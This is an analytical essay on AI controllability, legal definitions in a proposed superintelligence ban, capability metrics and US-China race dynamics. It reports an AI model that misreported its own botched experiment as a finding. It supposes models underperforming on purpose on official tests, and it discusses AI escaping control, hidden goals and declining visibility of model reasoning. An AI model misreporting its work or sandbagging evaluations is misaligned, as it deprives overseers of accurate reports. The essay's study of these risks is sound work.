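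*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that probably no one could prove a system safe even if it were, because the system would keep adapting in a world nobody can fully describe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised." That objection alone would also rule out confidence in bridges, whose safety depends on the same physics. But a superintelligence, unlike a bridge, might search for ways the engineer's model differs from the world.

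Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science, also shows that no single method can decide how every possible program will behave. But developers only need to build one program whose behaviour they can establish, as the heater's designer did. So these arguments give good reasons to expect control to be very hard, but they don't prove it impossible.

Amodei thinks that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks it is a mistake to treat disaster as a fixed probability, like a throw of "grim cosmic dice." He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

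The year's evidence gives him some support. OpenAI identified causes of the July attack that it could work on, and Kutasov and Chen both got fixes to carry over to new cases. Engineering normally progresses this way, but engineers learned to build safe bridges partly from the collapse of unsafe ones, and that method works only while people can survive the failures. Amodei's second condition has also become harder to meet, since models now do more of their thinking out of sight.

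Successful predictions would help Amodei's side most. Before training a more capable model, a company would state how often it expects the model to break its limits. Outside evaluators would then try to make the model do so in situations the company had not chosen. If the predictions held for several successive generations, developers would have something like the theory that bridge builders use. Researchers could also plant hidden goals in models and test whether a separate team can find them without relying on any of the models' statements. If Amodei is right, finding these goals should get easier, or at least no harder, as models grow.

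Aguirre's case would be stronger if each generation of AI failed more often, or in ways that were harder to detect, even as companies spent more on safety. The decline of readable reasoning is an early sign of that, though better internal monitors could reverse it. A proof that no overseer can keep a much more capable system within limits would settle the argument in his favor, provided its definition of control matched what people want from control. Failure to find a method of control, even for decades, would not prove that none exists.

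All this evidence would come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, so someone would still have to judge whether it applied to the next, more capable system. Amodei would continue in small steps and stop if the results turned bad. Aguirre would want the guarantee first, because developers might not get a second chance if a system escaped their control.

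## Can a law define the AI it forbids?

A government that agreed with Aguirre would still have to define which systems need his guarantee. Drug law shows how hard such a definition can be to write. The United States bans drugs mainly by listing chemicals, and in the 1980s underground chemists stayed within the law by selling close variants of the listed chemicals. In 1986 Congress extended the ban to anything "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs, and lawyers have argued about that phrase ever since.

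Lawmakers regulating AI face the same choice between a narrow definition, which developers can design around, and a broad one, which catches products people already use. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model in November 2026, is a good test case because informed people disagree about what kind of AI it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI," meaning its abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in September that his company's rival model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. According to Axios, he said this on the day Sanders announced his bill.

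### How the definitions differ

Intelligence is the hardest to judge of the three properties in the Future of Life Institute's test, because a general system must match human experts "across a broad range of tasks."

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't mention autonomy in its main definition. The early summary by Sanders and Casar required a system to "match or exceed" human performance, while the bill they introduced requires it to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Under either wording, a system that only answered questions could be a superintelligence. Under the institute's test, the same system would fall outside the AGI tier because it lacks autonomy.

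The Act also forbids any system that could disempower humanity or that has any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans. The wording of the first trait matters most for current models. Reason quotes it as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development.

An earlier Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938, comes closer to the institute's approach. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

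### Fable 5.2 under each definition

Fable 5.2 easily counts as general, since GPT-4 did. The evidence on autonomy comes from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. If a trading bot counts as autonomous, then a model that can do more than three days of skilled work unaided surely does too.

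Intelligence is harder to judge. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

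Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82% against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure of judgement in the October round of the same test. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a major finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it.

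On this evidence, it is debatable whether Fable 5.2 matches experts "across a broad range of tasks." But the Future of Life Institute cites OpenAI's o3, a much weaker model from early 2025, as an example of strong intelligence. If o3 qualifies, so does Fable 5.2, which would make it an AGI that Anthropic could not release without a formal proof of control.

The Act's main definition depends on which humans the regulator uses for comparison. Fable 5.2 writes better code than the average adult, who can't code, but it is a worse researcher than Epoch's staff. To apply the word "most", the regulator also needs a list of tasks to count, and the result depends on which tasks it picks. Suppose Fable 5.2 beats people at tasks with checkable answers but not at tasks that need judgement. It would be illegal if the regulator tested seven of the first kind and three of the second, but legal if it tested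 four of the first and six of the second.

Neither METR nor Epoch tested whether Fable 5.2 could disempower humanity. To meet the definition, a model must be able to carry out a plan to do so, not just write one.

#### Does it "greatly accelerate" AI research?

METR's autumn study of Anthropic gives the best evidence on the first precursor trait, though it measured a company that uses several models, some unreleased, rather than Fable 5.2 alone. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to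 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than this. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument starts from the fact that progress comes from both computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half of it. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

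0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Finding better methods takes both work by researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the pace with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work. She gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

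So "greatly accelerate the process" could mean doubling the results or increasing the work behind them tenfold. A court would find it hard to rule that a tenfold increase does not qualify.

| Test | Verdict on Fable 5.2 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Probably an AGI, so release needs a proof | "Broad range of tasks," with o3 as an example |
| The Act's early summary | Probably forbidden | "Match or exceed" |
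| The Act as introduced: human performance | Probably legal if experts are the comparison | "Most," and which humans count |
| The Act: disempowering humanity | No evidence that it qualifies | The ability to carry out the plan |
| Precursor: AI research | Probably forbidden | "Automate," "greatly" and "process" |
| Precursor: deceiving humans | Almost certainly forbidden | "Capacity" |
| S. 2938 | Probably not a superintelligence | Superhuman performance |

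The deception trait covers the most systems. Fable 5.2 can write a convincing lie, and training it to refuse would not remove that ability. Even Pluribus, a 2019 program that bluffed professional poker players, arguably had this trait, though nobody thinks it was a step toward superintelligence.

### Would the Act outlaw today's models?

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would cover today's models, based on its sponsors' own description of them. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

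A press release has little weight in court, but the argument from the text is good. Its weak point is that "automate" could mean the whole process or any part of it. In November OpenAI reported that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That is a lot of automation, but well short of the whole process. If any part is enough, the bill would also cover the older models that companies have used for years to filter training data. American courts are supposed to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a developer might win this argument, but it would have to risk prosecution to find out.

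Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to outlaw these models. If current AI can hack computers and speed up its own development, a law that covered only more dangerous models would come too late. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't fit how the sponsors have presented the bill. They called it a ban on superintelligence, and Casar assured reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. Someone who supports banning a future superintelligence may not support withdrawing Fable 5.2.

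A better reply is that the new department could define the traits precisely in its rules. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. For example, the Sherman Act of 1890, an American competition law, forbids every contract "in restraint of trade," which taken literally covers almost any contract. In 1911 the Supreme Court limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, and prosecutors now mostly reserve criminal charges for clear offences such as price-fixing. The law has been workable despite its broad wording, but businesses waited 21 years for the Court to narrow it.

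The department could define the traits faster by rule, but only if Congress gave it that power. An agency can't permit what a statute forbids. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has also required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. Congress could solve this by adding that a system has a precursor trait only if it exceeds a level the department has published. Without such a clause, Anthropic could follow every rule the department issued and still break the law.

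### Why a number would not settle it

Replacing "greatly" with a number would help, but Anthropic has already tried this in its safety policy. The policy counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company's overall pace is twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and if automation is a plausible cause.

The results were very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

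METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought the company had already met it.

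Whether a company crosses the threshold also depends on what the regulator counts. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If a law counted only AI's share, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72, and Anthropic would be under the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so a regulator without inside access might miss it.

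#### Hours of work as a legal limit

A law could instead set a limit on a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to each model's results, to predict its chance of success from the time a task takes a person. If *t* is that time, *h* the model's horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

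When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *β* = 1, for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time on 27-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Because all three figures describe the same model, a law that bans AI able to do "a day's work" has to specify how reliably the AI must do it.

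A legal definition based on horizons must also specify the kind of work being measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable answer, which real research often lacks.

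The human times are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon might then really be 12 hours or 62. The trend was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

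Kinniment and colleagues put that doubling time at about 3.6 months, so a 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress. At the same rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. A limit far above the abilities of existing products when Congress started drafting could cover ordinary products by the time it voted.

Equal steps on this scale aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

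#### Uneven abilities and hidden ones

A single overall score would hide the unevenness that Mollick describes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and 164 in software engineering, and gave Claude Fable 5.1 164 and 167. A law that set the limit at 165 on the overall index would ban Astra and permit Fable, while the same limit on the software index would do the reverse. The indexes can also miss large differences in practical ability. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the overall index, but Hong found them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

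Developers have so far had a reason to make scores look good. Hong and colleagues note that companies sometimes train a model to do well on a particular benchmark. METR thinks this may explain part of the difference between its estimates of 1.9 and 1.4, because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A ban would reverse the incentive. A company that wanted to stay legal could train its model to do badly on the official tests, or test it with weak tools and little computing power. A model that recognised the test might also underperform without the company intending it.

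Some abilities are discovered only after a model is released, even when everyone is honest. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised a later GPT-3 version's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%, without any retraining. If a law had banned the ability to solve such problems, the developer would have been selling an illegal product without knowing it.

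### A list, a board or a burden of proof

Congress could keep **a list of dangerous capabilities** but attach a published test and a passing score to each one. This would give developers the most certainty. Anthropic, for example, could test Fable 5.2 and know before release whether the law forbids it. This approach is also the easiest to game, and the list would miss any danger nobody had anticipated. The department would need to revise the scores several times a year to keep up with the doubling of time horizons. A developer could reasonably ask for protection if its model had passed the tests in force at release.

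**An expert board with discretion** could consider a model's whole profile, including a mixture of strong coding and weak judgement that would make a single score misleading. The board created by the Act can only give advice. If its decisions were binding, a developer would have little certainty about a model until the board ruled on it by name. Advance rulings would help, as they do for companies unsure how the tax authorities will treat a deal. The experts would still disagree, as METR and Anthropic did after looking at much of the same data. A board with wide discretion could also favour some companies or punish others.

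S. 2938 is a compromise between fixed wording and discretion. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the Energy Secretary can propose a different definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it. This keeps elected lawmakers in control, but they would have to vote each time the definition became outdated.

**A burden of proof on the developer** would make a model illegal until its developer showed that it lacked the forbidden traits. The model's legal status before approval would be clear, but the developer wouldn't know what evidence would be enough to get it approved. It is difficult to show that a model can't do something when a new prompt might reveal that it can. Anthropic would probably fail to get Fable 5.2 approved, since it would have to argue that the model doesn't greatly accelerate AI research while its own staff report a twelvefold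 gain from its internal models.

Even if companies bear the burden of proof, the law must still define who has to apply. That definition can be crude, such as a count of operations or a company's spending, because a company caught by mistake would only have to run some tests and file a report, and nobody would go to prison. The board could then examine the models covered by the definition and name the ones it forbids. If Congress limited the 20-year sentences to people who defied such an order or hid a model from the board, Anthropic's staff would not have to guess what "greatly" means.

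## Would stopping in one country hand the lead to another?

President Trump's main argument against limiting American AI is that China would carry on without limits. He told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Roll Call reported that he also said the United States was "leading now over China by a lot." When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, David Sacks similarly said that the country had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. If they are right, a law that stopped Anthropic and OpenAI would mean that a company under the control of the Chinese Communist Party built superintelligence a little later.

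Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a version of the objection that does not depend on superintelligence. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use for hacking. This version is harder to answer, because a country could suffer from having worse cyber tools long before anyone builds AGI.

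The Future of Life Institute replies that an uncontrollable AGI would endanger its builder first. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this "a suicide race." He argued that an AGI could rapidly improve itself beyond anyone's control. The winning country might already have given such a system control of its power grid and nuclear forces. He wants the United States to compete by building Tool AI instead.

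If Tegmark is right that people would lose control of AGI, no country gains by building it first. The United States would then have a reason not to build AGI, but stopping would not protect Americans from a Chinese AGI that escaped human control. He has therefore also asked China to adopt binding standards.

Dario Amodei takes a middle view. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that the warning about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct." He would use export controls to widen the American lead, then use some of the extra time to make AI systems safe. With a two-year lead, for example, the United States might spend six months on safety. He admitted this might not work.

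Under Amodei's rule, a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer. So Trump's boast about leading "by a lot" is an argument for a short slowdown as well as against a long one. The rule also creates a problem for Amodei's own plan, because the extra year or two he hopes to gain is longer than some estimates of the entire lead. If those estimates are right, he would need a wider lead or an agreement with Beijing, and his plan includes seeking such an agreement.

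### When racing pays

Martin describes the American AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others will too. Whether the two countries are in the same position depends on how likely each thinks it is to lose control of AGI.

Suppose each country must either halt work on AGI or race to build it. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how much each government would value the outcome if nobody lost control, with the American value first.

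| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| **United States races** | 100, 20 | 75, 75 |

Losing control is worth 0 to both. Let *p* be the chance of that, and assume for now that it is the same whether one country races or both do. If China halts, the United States gets 60 by halting and 100 × (1 − *p*) by racing. Halting is therefore better when:

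100 × (1 − *p*) < 60, so *p* > 40%

If China races, the United States gets 20 × (1 − *p*) by halting and 75 × (1 − *p*) by racing, so it does better by racing. The next table gives the American results for three values of *p*. China's are the same with the countries swapped.

| Chance of losing control | If China halts: halt or race | If China races: halt or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
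| 10% | 60 or 90 | 18 or 68 | Race, whatever China does |
| 30% | 60 or 70 | 14 or 53 | Race, whatever China does |
| 60% | 60 or 40 | 8 or 30 | Do the same as China |

At 10%, both countries prefer a race (68 each) to a joint halt (60 each), so neither wants a treaty. At 30%, both would prefer a joint halt, but each could gain by cheating on it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would need penalties to work. At 60%, neither would gain by cheating. This is an assurance game, in which each country wants to halt if the other does and races only because it fears the other will.

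How much assurance a country needs also depends on *p*. If *p* is 60%, the United States should halt if it is more than about 52% confident that China will. If *p* is 80%, 22% confidence is enough. A government that is more afraid of AGI can therefore accept weaker inspections.

Both governments have to be afraid for either to stop, though. If Beijing put the chance of disaster at 60% and Washington put it at 10%, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would then race too. Trump has called fears of superintelligence a hoax, which implies a figure close to zero.

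A second racer probably adds to the danger, since each country has less time for safety when the other is close behind. Assuming otherwise favours racing. Suppose the chance of losing control is 90% if both countries race but 60% if China races alone. The United States would then get 7.5 by racing and 8 by halting, so it should stop even if China doesn't. This is the best case for halting alone, but it works only if the risk is very high and American restraint reduces it a lot. Few people outside groups like MIRI believe the risk is that high.

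### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This average is close to the six months that MIRI's treaty drafters assumed, but it leaves out unreleased models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest. Outsiders know less about any unreleased Chinese models than about the American ones.

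The gap in computing power looks much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 6, 2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

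There are at least two ways to convert that 7% into a lag in months. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a fourteenfold gap is about 3.8 doublings, or 27 months. The record in August 2024, 27 months before the estimate, was indeed about 80,000 H100s. Alternatively, if a Chinese lab had to match today's best American model with a fourteenth of the compute, using only better algorithms, it would need about 18 months at the central estimate of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency.

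So the same country can be 7, 18 or 27 months behind, depending on the measure. The lag in models is the shortest partly because training a good model doesn't require the world's biggest data centre. If each H100 equivalent did about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, Horinger could do 10<sup>26</sup> of them, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train, in:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (81,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.2 million seconds ≈ 14 days

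Even at a third of that speed, it would take six weeks. China's main shortage is computing power to run the experiments behind each model and serve customers at the same time. Faster AI research makes those experiments more valuable, so the compute gap may matter more in future than it has so far.

A month of lead also represents more capability than it used to. METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

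None of these figures directly measures how long Chinese companies would take to overtake American ones that had stopped, which is what matters for a halt. The Chinese companies would probably slow down without new American models to imitate, but they might speed up if American researchers and investors moved abroad.

### Chips, theft and open weights

China will struggle to close the gap soon using its own chips. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte. For 2028, it estimates 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output of computing power. Even if Huawei added smuggled memory equal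 to ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a less extreme estimate, which puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

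But China's computing power doesn't depend only on Huawei's output, because Chinese companies can also buy, smuggle or rent American chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, told senators in December 2025 that of the factors the United States could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools mattered most to China's ability to catch up (Chhabra 2025). Nvidia's H200 is more powerful than any chip Huawei sells. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

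The H200 is still the best chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent said in November that there had been few orders, because China was trying to build its own chips. Under the old rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) had meanwhile announced a rule to close that gap.

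*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. AI chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences. US officials suspect that one Singapore company, Megaspeed, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

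Better records of who uses which chips would help with verification as well as enforcement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that without customer checks, the US government can't know how China is using its computing power. A government would need that information to verify a halt.

Export controls lengthen the lead only if China can't copy the finished models. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets years of work at once, which eliminates the lead in that model. Publishing the weights also eliminates it, since anyone can then legally download them. A company can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is cheaper than discovering the same methods itself. A halt would limit these losses by leaving fewer new models to copy, and American companies could use the time to improve their security. But Chinese companies could still publish stronger models,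 which Americans could download despite a ban on building such models in the United States.

The controls also strain diplomacy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's early concern about misuse of AI in general became a concern about China in particular, followed by sweeping export controls in October 2022. Chinese officials can reasonably read a chip ban as an attempt to win the race rather than to make it safer, which makes assurance harder. But if the United States lifted the controls first, it would lose the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work. It would do better to relax them only in exchange for inspections.

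### What Beijing says

China already regulates AI before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register many services and pass a security assessment, mainly to control political content. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not stop a lab from building a dangerous model for its own use.

China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve."* The standards could cover training and internal use, but the agency has not announced any limit on capability.

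The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay is good evidence that loss of control is an acceptable concern in Beijing, but not evidence that Xi Jinping would give up AGI to prevent it.

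China has also negotiated with the United States. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

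The two governments described the result differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial here, but a similar one over the meaning of "training" could wreck a treaty. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

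On November 10 Bessent said the US and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

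So far the two countries have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of weapons, but neither has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes.

### How to test Beijing's intentions

We can't tell from Xi's speeches whether China would accept limits, because a government that planned to race would also want its rival to think it cared about safety. Actions that would set back a government planning to race are better evidence.

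China's planned AI law could show how seriously Beijing takes loss of control. If the law let regulators stop a training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba over that risk, and they used the power on a leading model, Beijing would have accepted a real setback. A law that covered only public chatbots would suggest that its main concern was still political content. If Beijing used the incident channel to report a serious failure at a Chinese lab before foreigners discovered it, it would probably be taking the channel seriously, because such a report would be embarrassing.

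Inspections would be the best evidence of whether a deal could work. China could declare its large data centres and let foreign inspectors check what the chips at Horinger were doing. If it refused every form of inspection, even when the United States offered equal access to its own sites, that would be strong evidence against a deal. So would the discovery of a large secret cluster, or a Chinese demand for advanced chips with no limits on their use.

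Some evidence about whether China would limit its AI is ambiguous. If Chinese companies trained fewer large models next year, they might be showing restraint or might have run out of chips. Low orders for the H200 are consistent with a plan to become independent of American suppliers, so they are weak evidence either way. Even a refusal to admit inspectors might reflect a fear of spying, which American companies would share.

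Washington has not yet made an offer that would test any of this. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," but Trump told reporters that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A small first offer could cover one data centre in each country, with inspectors checking only the number of chips and the size of training runs. It would not weaken either side's competitive position much, and Trump could propose it when he and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
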